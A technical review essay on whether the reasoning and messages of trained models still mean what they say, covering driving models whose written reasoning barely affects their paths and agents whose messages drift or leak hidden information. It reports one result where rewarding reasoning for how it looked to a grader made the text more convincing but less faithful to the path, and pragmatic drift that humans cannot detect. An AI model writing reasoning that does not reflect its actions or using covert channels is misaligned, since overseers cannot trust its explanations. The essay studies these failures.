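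It is less certain that the network learned to exaggerate. The controller was fixed in the main experiments, so the improvement must have come from different position estimates. Some of these estimates may just have become smoother, since the loss penalises abrupt changes in heading. Training only the two constants gave a similar improvement in the one scenario where the researchers tried it (to 22.67 cm, against 23.25 cm for training only the network). This fits the idea that the network was making up for a badly tuned controller. But the paper doesn't report how far the new estimates were from the true positions, which would settle the question.

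Jahncke and Betz acknowledge that the trained output is "not necessarily the ground truth position" and that this makes it harder to interpret. They therefore run an unchanged copy of the original network in parallel, so that a person can see where the car is. The controller doesn't read the copy's output, so that output has no more effect on the steering than PARA-Drive's boxes have on the path. But both networks report a position in metres, so subtracting one from the other shows how far the trained output has moved from its original meaning.

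### Does a smaller interface help?

A grid of features is a much larger interface than boxes and positions. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) found that a large interface can harm planning. They started with a PARA-Drive-like system with a grid of 100 × 100 vectors. They hid the far left and right strips of the grid from the planner, then merged neighbouring cells into single vectors. The success rate in the table comes from 220 simulated routes in which the car follows its own plans, and the path error comes from recorded drives.

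| Vectors available to the planner | Success rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36.36% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 41.97% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 48.18% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 57.43% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 40.91% | 1.73 m |

Reducing 10,000 vectors to 375 raised the success rate by 21 percentage points, but compressing further undid most of the gain. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner had used the large grid to memorise landmarks from the training routes. Its attention went to many distant or irrelevant places with the full grid and followed a simpler pattern with fewer vectors. The benefit was smaller on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real recordings, where the score fell from 86.6 to 85.6 when cells were not merged.

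The smaller interface is not much more readable. The attention maps are easier to look at, but they are a poor guide to what the planner uses. In one of the paper's examples, the planner attended strongly to a red light and the car drove through it. The 375 vectors have no labels, and each mixes information from 16 cells of the original grid. The detector reads the grid before compression, so compression can widen the gap between what a person sees and what the planner receives. For example, the detector can draw a correct box around a cyclist whose details the compression has discarded, or around a car in one of the strips hidden from the planner.

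A planner that reads only boxes could lose less in actual driving than scores on recorded drives suggest, particularly if boxes leave out the landmarks that a planner would otherwise memorise. Replacing vectors with boxes made planning much worse in Weng and colleagues' tests, but those tests used recorded drives. In Holtz and colleagues' experiments, the full grid and the best compressed one had practically the same path error on recorded drives but very different success rates. Testing this for boxes would require planners that read boxes and planners that read vectors to drive the same simulated routes.

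## Does a driving model's written reasoning determine the path it drives?

Sentences are a much smaller interface than a grid of features, and people can read them. Some driving systems now write them before every path, using vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. The model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a navigation command. It first writes a chain of thought, such as "The light ahead is red, so the car should slow down", and then outputs a path, either as more text or through a separate decoder. A passenger who reads the sentence will probably assume it explains why the car braked.

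### How the path can bypass the reasoning

Let x stand for the images, m for the car's own motion and n for the navigation command. The reasoning r and the path a are then

r = f(x, m, n) and a = g(x, m, n, r)

A language model generates each new piece of output from everything before it, so g has access to all four inputs, but the design doesn't force it to use r.

Some bypass is unavoidable, because a planner can't compute a path without knowing the car's current speed, and "slow down for the light" doesn't include it. A fair requirement is that the reasoning determines the decision and m supplies the numbers. If someone changes "slow down" to "keep going", the path should change to match.

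When a model learns by imitating recorded drives, its incentive to use the reasoning depends on how much the reasoning adds. For an ideal model, the average gain in the log-probability of the correct path is

I(a; r | x, m, n)

which is the information that the reasoning holds about the path once the other inputs are known. On a straight road at a steady speed, m alone predicts the next three seconds almost perfectly, so this gain is close to zero.

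### Training with and without reasoning

To find out whether reasoning affects planning, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset called DriveMind. It has about 50,000 samples from 61 kinds of driving situation, all from nuPlan, a collection of real drives with detailed labels. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample, given the images, the true positions of nearby objects, the state of the traffic lights and the path the human driver went on to take. It had to explain the driver's choice without mentioning that it knew the future. Reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and rejected two.

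The researchers used this data to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained several versions, each without some inputs or the reasoning. The table gives each version's scores for three-second paths, where higher is better. The open-loop score compares the model's path with the human driver's. In the closed-loop test, the car follows the model's plans while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

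| Inputs | Writes reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation | yes | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and navigation | no | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Motion and navigation | no | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, current motion and navigation | yes | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and navigation | yes | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
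| Images | yes | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Leaving out the reasoning changed the scores by less than 0.3 points, and a model that also had no images did just as well. A second model, based on LLaVA, scored 93.03 in the open-loop test without images or reasoning, and 92.22 in its full version. But removing information about the car's motion cut the open-loop score by about 35 points.

Song and colleagues propose, based on these results, that the model plans mostly from the car's motion and the navigation input, and that its reasoning is a by-product of training that does not cause the path. They call this the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis".

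The ablations alone can't establish this. The version without reasoning is a separate model that learned to plan another way. It shows that a model can reach this score without reasoning, but the model that writes reasoning might still use it. The large drop without motion inputs isn't evidence against the reasoning's influence either. The images appear to show a single moment, so without motion inputs the model couldn't get the car's speed from the images or the text, and it would plan badly even if it followed its reasoning perfectly.

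The ablations show that the test seldom requires a model to use images of the road. A model can score high by extrapolating the car's own motion, as the camera-free AD-MLP did on nuScenes. Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and regard the high scores as superficial.

### Changing the decision by hand

A more direct test used the first model in the table. After the model wrote its reasoning, the researchers replaced the driving decision in the text with an incompatible one from another situation, then had the model generate its path. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. If the paths had followed the new decisions, both scores should have fallen much further.

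This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, though the rest of the text still described the original situation. Song and colleagues report average scores, not how far individual paths moved. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene had just as little effect, with scores of 92.36 and 92.27.

In another test, the researchers took a version of the model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning and mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every output they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the correct manoeuvre, such as a left turn, but the path followed the mirrored motion history and went the other way.

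Their numerical probe adds a small false sideways velocity, δ times the car's speed v, and measures how far the end of the path moves from p to p′. Dividing by the distance that the false velocity would cover in the planning time T gives

‖p − p′‖ / (δvT)

A value of 1 means the endpoint moved exactly as far as the false velocity would have carried it. The model averaged 1.00 when δ was 0.02 and 2.17 when δ was 0.10, where the endpoint moved by 5.89 m. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model given no driving training, averaged 1.35 at the same setting.

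The probe shows that the path is very sensitive to the stated velocity. This sensitivity doesn't rule out an influence from the reasoning, because a planner can depend on both.

The attention analysis is also less clear than the paper suggests. As the model generated the path, its final layer gave 27.0% of its attention to the motion and navigation inputs, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. The shallow layer gave more attention to the reasoning (17.1%) than to the motion and navigation inputs (11.5%). Attention is a poor measure of influence anyway, as shown by the planner that attended to a red light but drove through it.

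### Rewarding the path for matching the reasoning

The reinforcement learning in the DriveMind study rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right output format. Planning scores fell slightly, to 92.25 and 91.74. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that even reinforcement learning fails to connect reasoning and planning. But none of their rewards depended on whether the path matched the reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a more suitable reward could connect them.

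NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the strongest attempt to make a driving model's written reasoning determine its path. The model learned from 700,000 video segments with "Chain of Causation" labels. Each label names a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding, changing lanes or stopping for a red light, and gives only the causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. People wrote some of the labels, and AI models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

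After supervised training on these labels, the developers used reinforcement learning with several rewards. For one of them, another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label.

1. A program converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left".
2. The program extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning text.
3. If the two match in both speed and steering, the reward is 1. If they don't match, or the program can't interpret the text, it is 0.

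The next table gives the results for a version with half a billion parameters. A close encounter is a near miss or worse with another road user.

| Training | Agreement | Reasoning grade | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
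| With a safety reward as well | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text, but the paths matched it less often. Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85 and made the paths more accurate, while the reasoning grade stayed at 4.5.

*Alpamayo-R1* also contradicts the finding that models plan equally well without reasoning. On difficult cases, supervised training with reasoning reduced the error of the best of six predicted paths from 0.994 m to 0.868 m, compared with training on paths alone. In 75 simulated situations, the car left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%. The results may differ from DriveMind's because *Alpamayo-R1* uses moments when the driver makes a decision and predicts paths over six seconds. The car's past motion would then determine less of its future path, and reasoning could help more.

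But the improvement doesn't have to come through the text. Learning to write about pedestrians may improve the shared network's internal features for them, and those features can improve the path directly. The occupancy labels in PARA-Drive helped in this way.

### Does agreement show that the reasoning caused the path?

Two outputs can agree because one causes the other or because both depend on the same inputs. Suppose that a model's reasoning correctly says "stop" or "go" in 95% of scenes, and that its path is also correct in 95% of scenes but makes no use of the reasoning. If the errors are independent, the two agree in

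0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

of all scenes. If there are more than two manoeuvres to choose from, the last term may shrink, but agreement is still at least 0.90. That is higher than the 0.85 in the table, even though editing the text in this hypothetical model would never change the path.

Reinforcement learning could raise agreement between the reasoning and the path in at least three ways, and the agreement reward is 1 in each case. The path might start to follow the reasoning, which is what the developers want. The reasoning might get better at predicting the path the model would have output anyway. Or both might shift towards common manoeuvres, which are easier to match.

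The lower path error in the third row fits the first explanation best, because better reasoning came with better paths only once training also rewarded agreement between the two. This doesn't prove the explanation, since the extra reward might have improved the paths in some other way.

Even if training links Alpamayo-R1's reasoning to the path its language model writes, that link may not carry over to the path the car drives. During training, the language model writes the path as a series of tokens, the form that reinforcement learning can adjust. In the car, a separate decoder generates the path from the language model's internal vectors for the images, the motion history and the reasoning.

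Agreement between the written reasoning and the path is still useful even if the reasoning doesn't cause the path. A mismatch is a warning that at least one of the outputs is wrong, and a passenger might reasonably want to know what the car is about to do. But an engineer can't tell from agreement whether correcting the reasoning would have prevented a crash.

### Contradictory reasoning on one scene

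In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose models and ten driving models, including Alpamayo-1.5, a later model from the same family as Alpamayo-R1. Most of the benchmark consists of 7,285 questions about causes in nuScenes scenes. For instance, a model has to distinguish between a green light that lets the car proceed, a pedestrian who would matter only after stepping into the road, and a parked car that has no effect.

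The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 45.8%. Four driving models did worse than guessing. Formatting may explain some of their low scores, since the researchers counted answers they couldn't parse as wrong.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1, which is not statistically significant. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Even a strong negative correlation would show only that models that answer more questions about causes correctly also tend to plan better, not that any one model's path depends on its reasoning.

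Chembu and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a hypothetical change to the prompt, such as a red light in place of a green one, and asking for a new path. Orion's path stayed practically the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD responded best, changing its path suitably in 48.7% of cases, although it had answered only 39.4% of the causal questions correctly. In these models, the ability to answer questions about causes seems largely separate from the ability to act on them.

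They then replaced the reasoning of four models in a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The five replacement texts called for caution because of an approaching pedestrian, emergency braking because the light had turned red, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The researchers also hid the images, the motion history or both, and judged by eye whether the five texts produced different paths.

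| Other inputs available | Alpamayo-1.5 | OpenREAD | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Cosmos-Reason2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Images | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Motion history | no effect | some effect | unusable paths |
| Neither | no effect | clear effect | unusable paths |

None of the models changed its path in response to written reasoning while it could see the images, with or without the motion history. OpenREAD could follow the reasoning only when the researchers hid the images. Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond to the text even when it had no other input. Removing its reasoning completely left its path almost unchanged, as long as it still had the images and motion history.

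The two texts about a pedestrian and a red light contradict the camera images, and a safe planner should arguably rely on the cameras over a false sentence. The texts about turning left and right are more informative because the scene is an open intersection where either turn might be possible. Ideally, the test would use scenes where the images allow several reasonable manoeuvres and only the text indicates which one to take. One scene is also very little evidence for a general claim about any of these models.

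*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on Alpamayo-1.5. It estimates how much each part of the system's language model matters for writing the reasoning and for generating the path. The two importance rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of 36 layers but diverged after that.

They then removed 24% of the model's parameters. When they kept the parts that mattered most for the reasoning, the error of the best of six paths rose from 0.84 m to 1.58 m. When they kept the parts that mattered most for the path, the error rose only to 1.01 m, and the model drove about as well in simulation as the complete one, scoring 0.783 against the complete model's 0.750. Yet this second model had lost most of its ability to answer questions about driving scenes. It scored 37.0% on them, no better than the 37.6% it would have scored by always answering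 "yes".

Removing 30% of the parameters gave a different result. The version that kept only the parameters important for the path had an error of 2.82 m, while one that protected parameters important for either the path or the reasoning had an error of 1.24 m. Kim and colleagues suggest that damaged reasoning made the paths worse, because the decoder receives the reasoning as input. If they are right, the text has some influence on the path in Alpamayo-1.5, contrary to the test on one scene. But pruning also damages the processing of images and motion, so these results can't isolate the effect of the text.

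### Lost influence, or none to begin with?

Joint training can have removed the reasoning's influence only if the reasoning had some before, which is impossible in some systems. *DriveRX* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning chain in which its model answers questions about perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. But the model answers each question from the images without receiving its previous answers, so neither an error about a pedestrian in the first answer nor its correction can affect the fourth.

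In the DriveMind models, the text could affect the path, but swapping the decision already had almost no effect after supervised training, so reinforcement learning can't have removed the influence. Supervised training might have removed it, but the researchers didn't swap the decision in the original general-purpose model. That model's open-loop score was only 31.50, so it had little competent planning for the reasoning to influence.

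If a later stage of training weakens the link between the written reasoning and the path, developers can change that stage or stop it early. If the link never formed, they would have to change the data or the inputs, for example by training on more situations in which the car's past motion isn't enough to predict the path.

Three of the studies compare stages of training, but they measure different things.

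| Study | Stages | Measured at each stage | Effect of replacing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | supervised training, reinforcement learning, both together | planning scores | tested after supervised training |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | supervised training, then three combinations of rewards | agreement, reasoning grade, path error | not part of the comparison |
| Chembu and colleagues | general-purpose models and driving models built on them | answers to causal questions | tested in four models on one scene |

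In *Alpamayo-R1*, agreement between the text and the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is the closest thing to a measured loss. The result also shows a risk of rewarding reasoning for how good it looks to a grader, because the text became more convincing while it described the path less reliably. However, the text may not have influenced the path at either stage, and agreement may have fallen only because the text changed more than the path did.

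Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with matched general-purpose models and found that the driving models answered causal questions less accurately, by 2.3 percentage points for OpenREAD and 33.7 for Alpamayo-1.5. They suspect that the agreement reward caused Alpamayo's large drop by favouring reasoning that fits ordinary paths, but this is a guess from three models whose training differed in many other ways. A model could also get worse at answering questions without any change in how much its reasoning affects its path.

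In the one scene where the reasoning was replaced, the general-purpose models didn't respond properly to the change either. OpenREAD, which is built on a Qwen model, did respond to replaced reasoning once the images were removed, so driving training may have created a link between reasoning and path that the original Qwen model lacked. To measure whether training weakens that link, researchers would have to insert the same replacement texts after each stage of one model's training and record how far each path moves.

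## What happens to messages when language agents are trained together?

A driving model that writes its reasoning and then its path is a single network, so researchers can't give its reasoning to a different planner. With two separate language agents, they can run a swap test by pairing one agent with a new partner, which can even be a person. Some early experiments on language drift used swap tests, and others compared the agents' messages with human translations.

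### From negotiation to translation

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, cite a 2017 negotiation experiment as evidence of language drift. Mike Lewis and colleagues had pretrained agents on human language and then rewarded them for how their negotiations turned out, and the agents' messages quickly diverged from human language. But it is hard to measure how far a negotiation message has drifted, because it is hard to say what the message should have been. Lee and colleagues therefore turned to translation, where a human translation shows what each message should say.

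In their system, one translator turns a French sentence into English, and another turns that English into German. Both had learned their halves from translated TED talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on image captions. For an English message m, the French–English translator received the reward

R = log p(German caption | m)

where the probability comes from the English–German translator, which was learning at the same time to predict the German caption from whatever message arrived. Nothing in this reward requires m to be English.

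The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The researchers tested two remedies, a language model and an image model, which appear in the last three rows.

| Training on captions | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English–German translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
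| Both translators | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image model | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model and image model | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points but lowered the English score by 14.8 points, a drop of more than half. Training only the English–German translator left the English unchanged and raised the German score by 6.1 points, so joint training added only 2.1 points beyond that.

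Much of the new English was ungrammatical, so anyone reading it could see that something was wrong. One message ended with "table" six times in a row and left out the man in the picture, although the German translation mentioned him.

Other changes were harder to spot. One pair of translators used "punk" to mean "child". In 15 of 35 captions where the human translation had "child", the message had "punk", and the German often came out correctly as "kind". No training data linked the two words, so the agents must have developed this meaning during joint training.

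Each remedy addresses one of these problems. One adds the message's log-probability under a model of ordinary English to the reward, which penalises ungrammatical text. The other adds a score for how well the message matches the picture that the caption describes. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that should mean two elephants and a lion. With neither term, the agents might say "floopy globber". With only the language-model term, they could say "democracy is a political system", which is grammatical but has nothing to do with the animals.

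The results partly follow this pattern. When the human text contained a word such as "the" or "a", the unconstrained translator produced it 57% of the time. The language model raised this to 72%, but raised the rate for verbs only from 17% to 18%. Adding the picture score raised the verb rate to 26%. The language model also made the translator overuse quotation marks, which are common in the text such models learn from and rare in captions.

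Both remedies also improved the German, so in this experiment the agents did not need to drift to get a better final result. Without constraints, they had settled on a worse solution. The text used to train the language model also mattered. With a language model trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia, plus the picture score, the English scored 26.24, close to where it started.

Lu and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2020, seeded iterated learning. Jacob and colleagues describe it as periodically updating a student model on data generated by a teacher trained with reinforcement learning.

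### Fluent, true and still misleading

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested its agents' messages on people. The speaker sees two clip-art scenes and describes one, and the listener has to pick the scene described. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener succeeds and −1 if not. Before this training, most of the speakers had learned to write captions from human examples.

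The table shows how often listeners picked the right scene when the two were similar. Guessing would give 50%.

| Speaker | Listener trained with it | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the original captioner | 79% | 69% |
| Captioner trained on human captions and the reward together | 94% | 71% |
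| Frozen captioner, with a module that picks captions | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen captioner, with a module that models the listener | 83% | 86% |

Retraining the captioner on the reward helped its partner but made its captions harder for people to understand. Its output could degenerate into "it is camping" followed by more repetitions of "camping". Penalties and further training on human captions made the text more fluent, but people still understood the resulting captions less well than the original captioner's.

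The best remedy was to freeze the captioner. It proposes 20 captions, and a separate module picks one. Only this module of the speaker learns from the reward, so the reward can influence which sentence the speaker uses but not how the captioner forms sentences. In the last row of the table, the module picks by estimating which scene a listener would choose after reading each caption. Freezing the captioner doesn't fully protect meaning, because a module can learn to pick false captions that its partner has come to understand. The version in the fifth row sometimes used "tree" where the picture showed the ground.

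Lazaridou and colleagues then let the module choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When this module was the only part of the speaker that learned from the reward, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When the image networks of both agents also learned, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

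In one case the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right scene. The two agents had apparently come to use the sentence to convey something more, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target image was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. It is also leakage, because the choice of sentence carries information that the sentence doesn't contain. Choosing one of five true captions can convey up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, more than the one bit the listener needs to tell two scenes apart.

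This problem showed up only when the trained listener was compared with people. Checking the captions for grammar or truth could not have found it, since people had written them for the right picture.

Freezing the listener instead of the captioner also helped in most cases. The frozen listener, trained on well-chosen human captions, provided the reward for new speakers. Human success rose from 69% to 75% for the retrained captioner with a penalty, and from 81% to 86% for the module in the fifth row. But it fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned from captions and the reward together.

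### Does an order to build a swordman still produce one?

In MiniRTS, the strategy game that Jacob and colleagues used, the instructor picks each order from a fixed list of 500 sentences that people wrote. The orders therefore can't become ungrammatical, and only their meaning can drift.

The agents first learned from 5,392 games in which one person gave orders and another carried them out. After this imitation stage they won 30.3% of their games against scripted opponents. Joint reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 65.7%, or 86.9% with three times as many games.

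For the swap test, the researchers replaced the instructor with one trained only to imitate people, which therefore used the orders as people do. They also trained an executor with three instructors at once, each playing a version of the game with different rules about which units are strong against which. They based this setup on the signalling-game proof that conflicting tasks can prevent drift.

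| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the imitation instructor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, one version of the game | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 |
| The same, three times as many games | 86.9% | 59.2% | 27.7 |
| Joint, three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% | 15.8 |
| The same, three times as many games | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 |

Even in the top row, the executor did much better with human-style orders than the original pair did (30.3%). It had become a better player and evidently could still process English well enough to use the orders.

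The executor also sees the game, but it probably did not learn to play well without the orders. On a new version of the game, the executor trained on three versions won 88.3% of games with an instructor trained for that version, but only 33.2% with one that gave random orders.

The same test shows why the differences in the table overstate the drift. With an instructor trained for a different version, the executor won only 41% of the time. That instructor's orders were probably understandable but wrong for the rules. The imitation instructor is likewise a weaker strategist than one trained to win, so some of the 17.3 points would have been lost even if every word had kept its meaning.

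The benefit of training on several versions also depends on which executor is the baseline. The executor in the third row played three times as many games as the one in the top row, because it played as many of each version as the other played of its only one. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison. These two executors do about equally well with the imitation instructor (59.2% and 60.7%), but the one trained on a single version does much better with its own partner. Measured from the original 30.3%, the single-version executor kept about half of its improvement after the swap, while the one trained on three versions kept about two thirds. This fits the idea that varied tasks reduce drift, but the effect is smaller than in the comparison with the top row.

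Jacob and colleagues also sampled orders that told the executor to make a named unit, and recorded which unit it actually trained. They put the results in a table with matches on the diagonal. The other entries would add up to 0 if the executor always trained the unit named, but they added up to 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three.

These totals show that training on several versions led to fewer mismatches, but not how many mismatches joint training had caused. The natural baseline would be an executor that has only imitated people, since it will also make mistakes, but Jacob and colleagues computed totals only for the two jointly trained executors.

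"Swordman" shifted more than other words, towards "spearman". The researchers' explanation, that spearmen are slightly stronger overall, is plausible, but the attack rules don't show such an advantage. Swordmen do 1.5 times the normal damage to spearmen and half to cavalry. Spearmen do 1.5 times the normal damage to cavalry and half to swordmen. The two do equal damage to the remaining units and take equal damage from them. If spearmen are stronger, the reason must be something else, such as their cost or the strategies of the scripted opponents. Making swordmen stronger and checking whether the word stops shifting would test the explanation.

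### Pipelines of large language models

Newer systems connect large language models to each other or to tools, and developers increasingly train the parts on a shared outcome. These agents start with much better English than the ones in MiniRTS, but they face the same problem, because a score for the final answer doesn't show which part was responsible for it or whether the messages between parts kept their ordinary meaning.

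Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, assign credit through probabilities. Their method, SysDPO, compares two complete runs of a system on the same request and makes the preferred run more probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original system called the reference. In one application, a language model writes three captions y₁, y₂ and y₃ for a request x, and an image generator draws a picture z for each. The probability of a run is

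p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) · p(z₁ | y₁) · p(z₂ | y₂) · p(z₃ | y₃)

The logarithm turns this product into a sum with a separate term for each output. Training can therefore adjust each model through its own terms, and no gradient has to pass through the words. (The image generator's probabilities are too hard to compute exactly, so Wang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the loss instead.)

Each request was for pictures in which some quality, such as brightness, increased step by step. Before training, the pictures were in the right order 32% of the time, compared with 17% for a random order. Training both models raised this to 73%, while training only the language model raised it to 65% and training only the image generator raised it to 38%.

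As with the translators, training one partner while the other stayed frozen achieved most of the gain. In the 65% version, the captions worked for an image generator that had never adapted to them, so they probably still described the pictures in ordinary language. We can't infer this for the 73% version, because the generator was trained too. Wang and colleagues score only the order and spacing of the pictures, not whether the captions kept their meaning. Giving the jointly trained model's captions to the original image generator would be a simple way to test this.

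The mathematics of SysDPO suggests that the reference protects the meaning of the intermediate text. People's preferences concern only the final output z, so the intermediate text y has no preference score of its own. Wang and colleagues prove that the method works in the ideal case where the reference gives every output the same probability. In that case, the ideal system also gives every intermediate text the same probability, no matter which final output follows, so the text would carry no information.

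A real reference model prefers some texts to others. Applying the paper's formula for ordinary preference training to complete runs gives

p*(y, z | x) = p_ref(y, z | x) · exp(r(x, z) / β) / G(x)

where r is the preference score of the final output, β sets how closely the system stays to the reference, and G makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential doesn't contain y. Dividing both sides by the total probability of z therefore removes it:

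p*(y | z, x) = p_ref(y | z, x)

Each final output would then come with the same mix of intermediate texts as before training, so a caption that described its picture well would still do so.

This protection comes entirely from the reference, and it holds only for ideal training with unlimited comparisons and sufficiently flexible models. The image generator may be unable to reach this solution because it doesn't see the original request, a problem that doesn't arise for a model that sees both the request and the intermediate text. With limited data, training can also favour any text that happened to appear in the preferred runs. If the final model didn't use the text before training, it still wouldn't use it under the ideal solution.

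In Wang and colleagues' other application, one language model drafts an answer and another refines it. The refining model also sees the question, so it can answer without using the draft. An AI judge preferred the jointly trained pair's answers to the untrained pair's 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% when only the refining model was trained. These comparisons don't test whether the final answer depended on the draft.

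In Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, each part of a pipeline instead receives its own learned reward.

1. The system runs up to the part in question, which produces two possible outputs.
2. The rest of the system continues from each output several times, and the final scores show which one tends to lead to better results.
3. A reward model learns to give that output the higher score.
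4. Developers adjust the part to increase this reward, and the reward model keeps learning as the other parts change.

Across five systems, including medical question answering and product recommendation, OPTIMAS improved final results by an average of 11.92% over the best alternative. Its local rewards ranked the better of two outputs higher 78% of the time. A general-purpose language model that read and judged the same outputs chose correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. So an output that looks good to a reader may not be the one that helps the rest of the system.

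A local reward doesn't necessarily protect the meaning of the intermediate text, because it measures how useful the text is to later parts of the system as they currently behave. In MiniRTS, it would reward the order "create swordman" whenever training spearmen won the game. In one question-answering system, the reward model came to score short outputs higher because the measure of the final answer favoured brevity, and the improved prompt then limited the length. That change is harmless and easy to understand. But Wu and colleagues don't test for changes in meaning, and a prompt or model that exploited a misreading would earn the same kind of reward.

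### Rewarding an agent for following the plan

*PilotRL* comes closest to measuring meaning. It trains one language model as both planner and executor, in three stages. In the first, another AI model grades whether each action follows the current step of a plan fully, partly or not at all, and this grade is part of the executor's reward. The second stage rewards good plans. The third rewards only the correct format and the final outcome, so following the plan is no longer rewarded directly.

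In the third stage, the grades stayed stable and even rose slightly for the one model whose training the researchers tracked. They should have fallen if joint training encouraged the executor to reinterpret the plans. The grade for the plans dipped and then recovered, which the researchers attribute to the planner adapting to what the executor could do.

This is encouraging, but joint training lasted only one of the four passes through the data. The grades also measure only whether plans and actions agree, which could happen without the executor following the plan. The planner revises its remaining steps after every action, so it could learn to describe what the executor would have done anyway. Changing a step by hand and checking whether the next action changes too would show whether the executor follows the plan.

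Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, train two separate models, a planner and an executor, to answer questions by searching for information. The executor first learns to follow plans while the planner is frozen, and then the planner learns while the executor is frozen. Because only one model changes at each stage, the two can't develop a code together. They could still reach one in two steps, if the executor learned to misread plans in a useful way and the planner then learned to use that misreading. The planner also keeps learning while the system is in use.

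The system improved the results of GPT-5.4, a commercial model, by up to 9% when GPT-5.4 acted as the executor. This resembles a swap test, because plans in a private code shared with the original executor would probably have been of little use to GPT-5.4. But the system also stores and retrieves successful searches, and the planner can adapt to its new partner, so the improvement can't be attributed to the meaning of the plans alone.

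| System | How credit reaches each part | Evidence about the intermediate text |
|---|---|---|
| SysDPO (Wang and colleagues) | through each model's share of the probability of a preferred run | none; the scores concern final outputs |
| OPTIMAS (Wu and colleagues) | through a learned reward for each part that predicts the final score | none; the local rewards measure usefulness |
| *PilotRL* | through separate training stages, then a shared reward for format and outcome | an AI model's grades for following the plan |
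| Memory Intelligence Agent (Qiao and colleagues) | by training each agent while the other is frozen | indirect: better results with an outside executor |

### How well do agents follow plans before joint training?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* shows why a team should measure how closely its agents follow their plans before training them together. Otherwise, the team could blame joint training for a gap that already existed. The study didn't train any models. It asked a language model to write a plan, then gave the same model that plan as text while it worked on the task.

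The reported range, in which 22–45% of runs preserved the plan, covers three benchmarks and doesn't show all the variation. One model preserved only 12.1% of its plans on software engineering tasks, while the rates on a fourth benchmark, for web browsing, were 42–68%. Agents preserved long plans least often. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, they preserved 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of plans with six or seven.

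Part of this decline follows from the definition. A run counts as preserving the plan only if the agent carries out every step that the program can check, in the declared order, though extra actions in between are allowed. An agent that completes each step independently with a probability of 0.8 would preserve a six-step plan in only about 26% of runs (0.8⁶), even though it would complete 80% of the steps on average. The measurement is also uncertain, and people themselves often disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two human judges agreed with each other at 0.35, and the program agreed with them at 0.31 and 0.34.

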